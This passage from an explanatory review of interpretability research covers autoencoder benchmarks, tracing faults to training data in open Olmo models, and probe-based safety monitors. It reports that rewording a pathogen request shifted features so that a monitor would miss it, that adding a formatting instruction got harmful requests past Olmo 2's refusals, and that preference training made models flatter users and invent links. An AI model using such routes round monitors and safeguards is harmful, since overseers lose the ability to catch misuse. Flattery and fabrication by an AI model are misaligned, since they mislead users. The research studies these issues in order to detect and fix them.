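| What the researcher selects | Gemma, position of the right option | Gemma, continent of a city | Llama, carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the concept | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues call any single number in an activation a neuron. Distributed alignment search, in the first row, trains new directions on examples of the concept and did best overall. For the next three rows, the software learned which neurons, components or features to use. The sparse autoencoder features, taken from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were no better than neurons.

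The first method has an advantage because it trains its directions to get a high score on this test. It could find a direction like the diagonal one in the date example, which changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. The private test wouldn't reveal this if the same route also worked on new items. A low score can also be hard to interpret. No method clearly found the carried 1 in either model, which could mean that the methods are poor or that the models don't add numbers that way.

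A bigger limitation for someone investigating a model's failures is that, in this track, Mueller and colleagues dropped every item where the model got either the original or the counterfactual wrong. The scores therefore measure how well methods explain correct answers, and a method that scores well may not explain mistakes.

### What the 2025 shared task improved

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability, invited researchers to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from three teams in the circuit track. One team averaged the importance scores from several methods. Another repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. It then chose the remaining connections jointly instead of one at a time. The third scored whole paths from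 input to output.

The improvements were small where CMD was already low. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, averaging reduced it from 0.05 to 0.04. CPR improved more, from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen on the name task, but values this far above 1 mean that the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did. Some methods also worked well in one setting and badly in another. The path method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, which is not far from random. The results include no entries for the harder science questions, where there was the most room to improve.

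The only team in the concept track made large gains by using a nonlinear map from activations to concepts. Such a flexible map has the same weakness as a flexible probe.

### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Developers of sparse autoencoders used to compare them mainly on reconstruction error at a given number of active features, but a low error doesn't guarantee useful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates more than 200 autoencoders, covering seven designs, on eight measures. The autoencoders were trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and have dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Neuronpedia hosts the results.

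Four of the measures test whether features keep concepts apart:

- For sparse probing, the software picks the one or few features most closely tied to a concept and checks how well they predict it.
- For the RAVEL test, it copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French.
- For spurious correlation removal, it trains a classifier for professions on data where profession and gender coincide. It then removes the features tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at professions.
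- For targeted probe perturbation, it removes the features for one profession and checks that only that profession's classifier gets worse.

Matryoshka autoencoders, the type used in Gemma Scope 2, did best on these four and on absorption, although they were worse at reconstruction than some others. For most other designs, larger dictionaries did worse at keeping concepts apart.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures themselves. He is also one of the authors of SAEBench. First he scored the same Gemma Scope autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. From the spread he worked out how far apart two autoencoders must score before a single run of each can tell them apart:

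| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the difference has to be almost as large as the score itself. Chanin then tracked autoencoders during training. When the software removed 500 features, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. He also trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each round of training.

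Chanin advises researchers to stop using two SAEBench metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Two of the Matryoshka design's five wins on SAEBench were on these metrics, so the case for that design now depends on the other three wins and on a test with known features.

### Testing with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides that test by generating artificial activations. The data has 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of about 34 of them on average. The features vary in how common they are. Most belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The autoencoders have only 4,096 features, because a real model probably also has more features than any autoencoder trained on it.

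To score an autoencoder, the software pairs its features one-to-one with the real directions and averages how closely the two directions in each pair align. A perfect match scores 1. In Chanin's audit, 35 trained autoencoders scored between 0.56 and 0.79. As before, Matryoshka did best of the five designs despite poor reconstruction. Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed activations well without learning the real features, by exploiting the small overlaps between directions.

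The artificial data revealed another fault in SAEBench. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the real directions, but the spurious correlation removal metric ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. Sparse probing agreed much better with true quality but hardly distinguished good autoencoders from one another, because almost all of them reached an accuracy above 99% with 16 features.

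SynthSAEBench is an easy test in one respect, because every activation is a sum of feature directions, which may not be true of a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails even on this test is unlikely to work on a real model.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The strongest objection to sparse autoencoders is that simpler methods often work better. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on the original activations. The ordinary probes performed better even with little data, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data, where autoencoder features might be expected to help. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results on a safety-related probing task in 2025 and announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The company still released more sparse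 autoencoders that December, as part of Gemma Scope 2.

Steering results are similar. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. According to Chanin, autoencoder features did worse than both asking for the concept in the prompt and difference-in-means, a steering vector made by subtracting average activations instead of single ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. The two versions changed different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

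Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds and found that only about 30% of the features matched. The rest may still be meaningful, since a model could have more real features than one dictionary can hold, and each run could find a different selection. In that case, a single dictionary would be an incomplete list of the model's concepts.

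A high labelling score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and in several settings the overall labelling scores were similar to those for trained models. This can happen because the input text has structure of its own. Random layers still turn the word "basketball" into a different activation from "recipe", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "basketball" and a judge can label it correctly. Korznikov and colleagues kept the real model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly randomised autoencoders matched trained ones on labelling, sparse probing and changing the model's behaviour.

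Defenders of sparse autoencoders, such as Peng and colleagues, say these comparisons leave out the main purpose of a dictionary. Unlike a probe or difference-in-means, a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, which researchers can then test by other means. This is a good reason to use a dictionary at the start of an investigation, but the suggestions may still be wrong. The argument would be stronger if a benchmark counted how many new and true findings a dictionary leads to.

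Newer designs are also better than older ones, as the Matryoshka results show. Autoencoder features can beat neurons at predicting a concept from very few units. In SAEBench, features from every autoencoder did much better at sparse probing than the same number of raw neurons, which reached 65%. The concept track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark didn't limit the number of units, which may be why neurons did as well there. A few features are easier for a person to inspect than hundreds of neurons, even when both predict the concept equally well.

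### How much rewording an explanation survives

An explanation should usually still hold when someone says the same thing in different words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the 20 most active features on a sentence and checked how many remained in the top 20 after a change of wording. They tested five open-weight models with published autoencoders or transcoders. The figures are approximate averages over layers, converted from the overlap scores in their paper:

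| Model and dictionary | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

In one example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed its main features to ones about workplace culture. A monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through.

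Testing some rewordings of a sentence can't rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff instead calculated a guarantee for a whole region of activations around a sentence, including mixtures of synonyms that no real sentence would produce. For an autoencoder on GPT-2's layer 6, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay. Retraining the autoencoder to improve the guarantee cut the proven limit on its reconstruction error by about 90%, but the features were still nearly as easy to change.

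The dictionary is only part of the cause. Replacing one word changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful explanation has to change when the model's computation does. A listed synonym can also change a sentence's meaning. A guarantee for every point in a region is much stricter than ordinary use requires, and so far it covers only one layer at a time.

### Repeating the experiments

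Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. Researchers have begun this work by repeating the circuit-tracing results and an experiment on the four attention heads in GPT-2 that pass on the position and identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues ran that experiment on new sentences and tried to separate the two kinds of information. The original finding held up, and their results made it more precise. Among all ways of dividing up whole heads, the best fit assigned the position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Selecting directions within the heads fitted even better.

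Other projects are trying to make replication easier. Lin and colleagues describe a tool that Zach Goldfine built while learning interpretability research. A user tells a coding agent which paper to repeat and on which open model, and the agent submits the results to a shared collection. Goldfine's first draft used six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a study of emotion concepts by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. Neuronpedia plans to list such replications in a public index that anyone can add to.

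A replication on a different model tests whether a finding generalises. If it fails, the original may still be right about its own model. Checking the original result requires rerunning the same code on the same weights, and even that may not reproduce it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that reruns experiments by other AI research agents. Code that failed to run was a common problem. In one study of how a model completes acronyms, the agent found an overlapping circuit, but all three reruns gave it a score of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between competing methods.

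### Questions to ask about an explanation

Someone who reads that the "American dates" feature caused the mistake in the contract could ask these questions before accepting it:

1. Does the label predict where the feature is active in new text, including near misses such as British dates, prices and fractions?
2. Does the same procedure also produce good labels for a model with random weights? If it does, the label alone says little about what this model has learned.
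3. Does the answer change when someone reduces the feature, and does it stay the same after an equally large change to an unrelated feature? The researcher should add only the difference, h′ = h + D(z′ − z). Replacing the whole activation with the autoencoder's version also removes everything the dictionary missed, and that alone could change the answer.
4. Could the change have worked through a route that the model doesn't normally use? It helps to use feature values from real sentences and to check that the later steps in the proposed circuit change as predicted.
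5. Would a plain probe or difference-in-means, trained on the same examples, do just as well?
6. How many mistakes does the explanation cover? A feature that accounts for one misread date may play no part in the next ten, and a study that dropped the model's wrong answers can't settle this.
7. Does the result hold for reworded contracts, and with a dictionary from another training run?
8. Has anyone else run the code on the same weights, and did the researchers report the attempts that failed?

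## Tracing a failure to the training data

An explanation can hold up under these questions without showing where the fault came from. If the "American dates" feature does cause the mistake in the contract, the model may have seen far more American dates than British ones in training. Nobody outside Google can confirm that, because the company has not published Gemma's training data. With a fully open model, outsiders can search the training text, compare checkpoints to see when a fault appeared, and retrain the model on altered data to see whether the fault goes away.

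### Models released for this research

In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints saved throughout. Researchers have used it to study how models memorise information and develop new abilities (Wiggers, *Introducing Olmicro*, 2026). But the Pythia models were only pre-trained, so they can't contain a fault introduced at a later stage of training.

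Ai2's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that also covers the later stages of training, with data, code and checkpoints for every stage. Dolma 3 is the pre-training text, and Dolci contains the example answers, preference pairs and practice problems used afterwards. Someone tracing a fault can test the checkpoint from the end of each stage with the same questions. If the fault first appears after preference training, the search narrows from more than a billion documents to about 260,000 pairs of answers.

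Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint with something changed. Ai2 describes how Hoyeon Chang and colleagues did this with an Olmo model, adding new facts to the data and watching the model learn and later forget them.

On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with little computing power. The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). Four of every five layers use a recurrent design, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, as attention does. Ai2 estimates that the largest model needs 1.55 gibibytes of memory for a context of 64,000 tokens, about a fifth of what it would need with attention in every layer. Some newer open-weight models, such as Qwen3.5, also mix recurrent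 and attention layers, so Olmicro resembles them more closely than Pythia does.

### Searching for the model's own words

The simplest way to trace an answer is to search the training data for its phrases. Ai2's OLMoTrace does this for Olmo models with an Infini-gram index, a kind of index that researchers also use to look for leaked test questions.

A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, but the model may have learned it elsewhere or put the words together itself. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study the moral judgements of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 in several languages. Matches were sparse, and most were in the model's reasoning and explanations rather than in its final decisions. Text from the later training stages matched relatively often, but this may be only because it contains step-by-step explanations in the style of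 the model's answers. The moral views may still have come from pre-training.

Exact matching works best for text a model repeats verbatim, such as a false quotation or made-up statistic from the training data. It is much less useful for a habit like overconfidence, which isn't tied to any particular phrase.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions don't need matching words. They estimate how much a training document changed the model's performance on a question. The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it, and the gradient g lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on document d moves the weights by −ηg_d, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss on question q therefore changes by about

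−η (g_q · g_d).

Suppose a model has two weights and the question's gradient is (2, −1). A document with gradient (3, 1) gives a dot product of 5, so with η = 0.01 a step on that document lowers the loss on the question by 0.05. A document with gradient (−1, 2) gives a dot product of −4, so a step on it raises the loss by 0.04.

This covers a single step. The classical influence function estimates the effect on the fully trained model:

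influence = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here H is the Hessian, a table of how each gradient changes as each weight changes. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EKFAC and TrackStar.

Influence scores for single documents are noisy, so *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averages them over large groups to find out which parts of Dolma 3 support different abilities in Olmo 3 7B. The team, from Georgia Tech, EleutherAI and elsewhere, sorted web documents into 576 groups by combining 24 topics with 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, and estimated their influence on four benchmarks.

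Three of the four benchmarks, which test science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge, had similar patterns of influence across the 576 groups, correlating with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The fourth, SocialIQA, tests social reasoning, such as what someone probably feels or intends, and its pattern correlated with theirs at no more than 0.22. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), stories and conversations had an unusually strong influence on SocialIQA, while technical documentation and science writing had more influence on the other tests.

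The researchers then checked the estimates by unlearning, which means training a model further so that it gets worse at predicting chosen documents. They did this with the most influential documents in each topic and, for comparison, with random documents from the same topic. If the estimates are right, the influential documents should do more damage. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, gives the median results of 72 comparisons for each benchmark:

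| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC, harder part | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The estimates passed the test for social reasoning. For the two MMLU sets, the effect was too small to be sure of, and for ARC, unlearning the supposedly influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Unlearning is also just a substitute for training a new model without those documents, which would take far more compute.

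The averages show the influence of a typical document in a group rather than the group's total influence, and some groups are over 100,000 times larger than others. If a group's documents have ten times the usual influence but there are only a thousandth as many of them, the group contributed a hundredth as much to the finished model as a typical group. The group with the strongest average influence on SocialIQA, which combines the topic "literature" with the format "customer support", may not be large.

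Few outsiders could repeat the study, which took about 37,000 hours on graphics processors. Matlin and colleagues have also decided not to release the scores of individual documents.

### The failure in Olmo 2

Frank Xiao (California Institute of Technology) and Santiago Aranguri (Goodfire) used activations to trace a fault in Olmo 2 to its preference data, then retrained the model to check the finding (*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, 2026).

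They compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, from just before and just after preference training. The earlier checkpoint almost always refused harmful requests. The later one usually did too, but it sometimes complied when the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction. On 120 such prompts, with 100 answers to each, 7.63% of its answers were harmful. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2.

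Ordinary safety tests missed this because they present harmful requests on their own, which Olmo 2 refused. An evaluator would have had no obvious reason to add a formatting instruction, although users often write them.

To find what had changed, Xiao and Aranguri turned both the model's behaviour and its training data into vectors. Let a(p, r) be the residual stream at one layer of the earlier checkpoint, averaged over the tokens of answer r to prompt p. If the earlier checkpoint gives answer r₀ and the later one gives r₁, the change in behaviour is

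v = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀).

Each item in the preference data has a prompt p_d, an accepted answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Training pushes the model towards the accepted answer, so its direction is

u = a(p_d, r⁺) − a(p_d, r⁻).

The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

If v is (3, 4), a pair with u = (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, one with (4, −3) scores 0, and one with (−4, −3) scores −0.96. A high score means that training on the pair pushes the model in roughly the same direction as its behaviour changed.

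The researchers first searched without a particular fault in mind. They computed the scores between a random sample of user prompts and a random sample of preference pairs, using all the layers together, and had a program group similar rows and columns of the resulting table. In one group of prompts, the model put titles in bold, and in another it gave longer replies to greetings. A third group contained harmful requests that the later checkpoint had answered, matched with preference pairs in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

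People then had to read the third group and work out the role of the formatting instructions. Goodfire's own account of the work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, is more cautious than the paper on this point. It says the group mixed this kind of request with other harmful ones, and it doesn't claim that grouping alone would lead someone to the same fault again.

Once they knew the pattern, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that triggered the fault cleanly. They averaged the 150 behaviour vectors and ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by their score against that average. Most of the top pairs contained harmful requests, and their labels appeared to be swapped, so that compliance counted as the better answer. The labels came from an automatic process in which twenty language models supplied the answers, GPT-4o graded them, and the highest-graded answer became the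 accepted one.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated the preference training. They compared their ranking with random selection, a gradient method called LESS, and a language model that judged how toxic the answers were. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining, compared with 7.63% on the original data:

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
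|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Activations | $30 | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by about 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. This is strong evidence that those pairs caused much of the fault. Removing the pairs did not change the model's mathematics score, but swapping their labels lowered it from 72.5% to 68.2%. Swapping the labels of random pairs lowered the score about as much.

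The 78% also overstates the ranking's effect, because swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced harmful answers by 35%. Retraining adds noise too. Random removal gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, and the paper's error bars cover only variation from the choice of test prompts. Gaps of about a point between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better. With 3,000 pairs removed, the judge and the gradient method both did better than activations.

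The $30 covers ranking the pairs once the average vector exists, but not selecting the 150 requests. To select them, the researchers had each checkpoint answer all 8,000 requests a hundred times with the formatting instruction and a hundred times without. A language model then scored all 3.2 million answers, whereas the judge in the table read only about 760,000. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, so it still costs more than the activation method. Someone who already has a few clear examples of a fault could skip most of the selection work.

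Removing all the data from the worst source models worked best. The researchers counted how often each of the 20 models appeared among the top-ranked pairs and dropped the four that appeared most often. With a variant of the activation score, this reduced harmful answers to 1.17% and didn't hurt performance in mathematics.

### Predicting a change before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes from the preference data alone. They work at Goodfire, which is building the method into a product.

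The researchers ran the pairs in Dolci through a model with a sparse autoencoder and grouped features that tend to be active together. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the accepted answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They sorted the pairs by subject and compared each subject's average with the average for the rest of the data. Suppose a group of refusal features averages −0.2 on fiction and +0.1 elsewhere. They would predict from the difference of −0.3 that training will make the model refuse requests for fiction less often.

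They then ran the preference training, collected answers from before and after, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.9). The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire had trained on Dolci, though people often connect the figure with Olmo 3 because Dolci is Olmo 3's dataset. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figure doesn't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on other kinds of request. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, which often made up about 0.1% of the data, R² fell to 0.58.

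One prediction was that preference training would weaken safeguards, and tests confirmed it on other models, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The training made them comply with more harmful requests, but also refuse fewer harmless ones. The method also found narrow changes that few people would test for. Llama became more likely to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, to invent web links on sensitive subjects, and to name the benchmark that a question came from.

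Preventing these changes was harder than finding them. For the safeguards, the most consistent remedy was reward shaping, which lowers the training reward for an answer in proportion to how strongly it shows the unwanted feature. Across four narrow behaviours, even the best remedy gave a statistically reliable improvement only on the invented links, and that improvement was partial. When the researchers removed preference pairs containing an odd kind of fan fiction, Llama still became more likely to write it. They found many more examples in the data from the previous training stage, where the model had learned from single example answers.

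This work depended on the published data. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 (2026) that his team could change one part of the Olmo pipeline and measure the effect against the official checkpoints, so they "didn't have to guess" which part was responsible.

### When removing the data doesn't help

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee report that filtering often fails. They started with a version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that had not yet been trained on example answers, and trained a small set of added weights on 25,000 of those answers, about 1% of the full set. They then looked for the data behind seven behaviors, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

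They ranked the training examples with a probe, a language-model judge, an activation method based on Xiao and Aranguri's, and EKFAC. For each habit, they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Filtering clearly affected only refusal. For most of the other habits, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones.

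In one of the failures, fewer than 0.2% of the examples described feelings or concerns as valid, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model do so less often. In another, deleting the bold markup from every example didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

The ranking methods did work on an easier problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the risky advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

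| Ranking method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

This shows that the software works, but the problem is much easier than the real one because half the data was harmful, all of it came from a single source, and the ordinary conversations didn't cause the fault.

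### Why filtering works for some faults

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits were already in the model. Olmo 3's mid-training, a stage between pre-training and training on the example answers, includes text in which an assistant answers questions, so training on any such answers may bring out a whole assistant character, along with its habits. When they trained the model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, which supports this explanation. Refusal appeared only when they added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding problems.

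The type of training could also matter. A preference pair shows which of two answers the model should move towards, while an example answer comes with no alternative for comparison. Another possible cause is Rosser and Lee's short training run, which produced a poor assistant whose answers passed a basic test of usefulness 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

But they could filter out refusal even with example answers and the short run, so neither can be the whole explanation. Habits that were already there can't be the whole explanation either, because the tests suggest that the model learned to validate feelings during this stage, and filtering didn't remove that habit.

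The explanation that best fits all these results is that filtering works when the responsible examples are fairly few and easy to recognise. Refusals are found in answers that decline a request, and the fault in Olmo 2 came largely from pairs that rewarded complying. A reassuring tone, by contrast, could come from thousands of friendly answers that never mention feelings. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It would help to repeat Rosser and Lee's experiment with the full training data, and Xiao and Aranguri's with a habit such as bold text, which also appeared in Olmo 2 during preference training.

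Anyone tracing a fault should find the stage where it first appears before ranking any training data, and should always compare removing the top-ranked data with removing data at random. If random removal works just as well, the cause may lie in an earlier stage or be spread across the whole dataset.

### What small models leave unsettled

Xiao and Aranguri's retraining results come from a 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model may need fewer bad examples to learn a fault, so removing 30,000 pairs might have less effect on it.

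Bhalla and colleagues partly got around the shortage of large fully open models by taking the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B and doing the later training themselves on public data. This lets researchers trace faults from the later training, but not those from Meta's unpublished pre-training data. Influence estimates are harder to extend to larger models. The computation needed for a gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 37,000 hours that Matlin and colleagues needed for a 7-billion-parameter model would become about 370,000 for one ten times larger. Matlin and colleagues have begun to repeat their study on two other open models, but both have 7 billion parameters.

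Testing Olmicro's five sizes should show how these results change as models grow, at least up to 2.7 billion parameters. Researchers will have to add the preference training themselves, since Ai2 released only base models. Amazon's Ergo is about 400 times larger than the largest Olmicro, so a trend among the five small models may not hold at that size. A fault that appears only in very large models can't be traced this way until someone releases such a model with its training data.

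## Using internal signals to check a model in tests and in use

Evaluators can watch for a fault even if they can't trace its source. Anyone who runs a model's weights can record activations during a benchmark or in everyday use. The recordings may change how a score should be interpreted, because they can suggest that a correct answer was a guess, that the model recognised the test, or that it has a harmful habit the questions didn't bring out. But it is usually easier to read the model's answers, or have a second model read them, so internal methods are worth using only if they find something those checks miss or cost much less to run.

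### Probes as monitors

A monitor raises an alarm when a session looks wrong, for instance because a user is planning fraud or the model is lying. Building one from a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect sessions and label each one good or bad.
2. Record the activations at one layer and train the probe on them, in the same way as a probe for grammar.
3. Choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad sessions but also flags more good ones.
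4. Test the monitor on sessions that differ from the training examples.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared such probes with asking the model whether a text was a problem. Asking worked reasonably well, but the probes did substantially better when there were enough labelled examples. With fewer examples, it helped to describe the monitoring task in the prompt and train the probe on the resulting activations.

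The fourth step matters because a probe can learn accidental differences between datasets. If every harmful request came from one dataset and every harmless one from another, a probe could score well just by telling the datasets apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* used 18 public datasets, including business requests, harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents, and tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on. The probes did worse than in the usual test, where the training and test items come from the same datasets.

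Long sessions cause another problem. Suppose 40 tokens in a session of 20,000 reveal a fraud, and the probe gives each of them a score of 5 and all the others 0. The average is 40 × 5/20,000 = 0.01, which no sensible threshold would catch. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes a probe that learns which tokens to count most:

score = α₁(v · h₁) + α₂(v · h₂) + … + α_n(v · h_n)

Here h_t is the activation at token t and v is the probe's direction. The weights α add up to 1, and each depends on the token's activation and position. If half the weight falls on the 40 revealing tokens, the score rises from 0.01 to 2.5.

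Two studies from 2025 tested probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In one, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise those that could lead to serious harm, then tested them on real conversations. They report an average AUROC above 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models used as monitors did about as well but needed roughly a million times more computation, because a second model has to process the whole conversation itself, while a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

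In the other study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe to detect deception. When they set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. They still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence.

Companies already use probes in their products. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a probe-based monitor that looks for personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. It did about as well as language-model judges and cost far less. Probes on sparse autoencoder features also handled the change from artificial to real messages much better than other probes did. That conflicts with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that ordinary probes are better under such changes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent comparison on the same data would be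 useful.

### Why most alarms can be false

Goodfire's October 2026 monitor for the open-weight model Kimi K3 reportedly caught 94% of bad sessions and raised false alarms on 8.7% of good ones. If 1% of 10,000 sessions were bad, the monitor would catch 94 of the 100 bad sessions but also flag about 861 of the 9,900 good ones. Only about one in ten of its 955 alarms would be correct.

If a share π of all sessions is bad, and the monitor flags a share s of the bad sessions and f of the good ones, the share of alarms that are right is

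πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on π, the share of sessions that are bad. If only 0.1% of sessions were bad, about one alarm in 93 would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal. With the deception probe's 1% false alarm rate and 95% catch rate, about half the alarms would be correct if 1% of sessions were bad.

A company that blocked a user at every alarm from the Kimi monitor would therefore mostly block innocent people. It would do better to send the flagged sessions to a language model for a second check. Suppose that this judge catches 90% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

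| Monitor | Sessions the judge reads | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 94 | 861 | 10% |
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Probe, then judge | 955 | 85 | 17 | 83% |

The combination catches slightly fewer bad sessions than either check alone, but it needs less than a tenth of the judge's work and raises few false alarms. The calculation assumes that the probe and the judge make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless sessions, more false alarms will remain.

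Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use this arrangement for their closed models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Anthropic's probes look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's look for cyberattacks. Anthropic reported that its system refused only about 0.05% of sessions in real traffic. In Google's tests, known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Both systems are meant to catch misuse by customers, not a model that misbehaves by itself.

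It is also hard to find out how many bad sessions a monitor misses once it is in use. In the Kimi example, six of the 9,045 sessions that raised no alarm are bad, so someone who reads a hundred of them at random will probably find no bad ones.

### Whether a probe adds anything to the text

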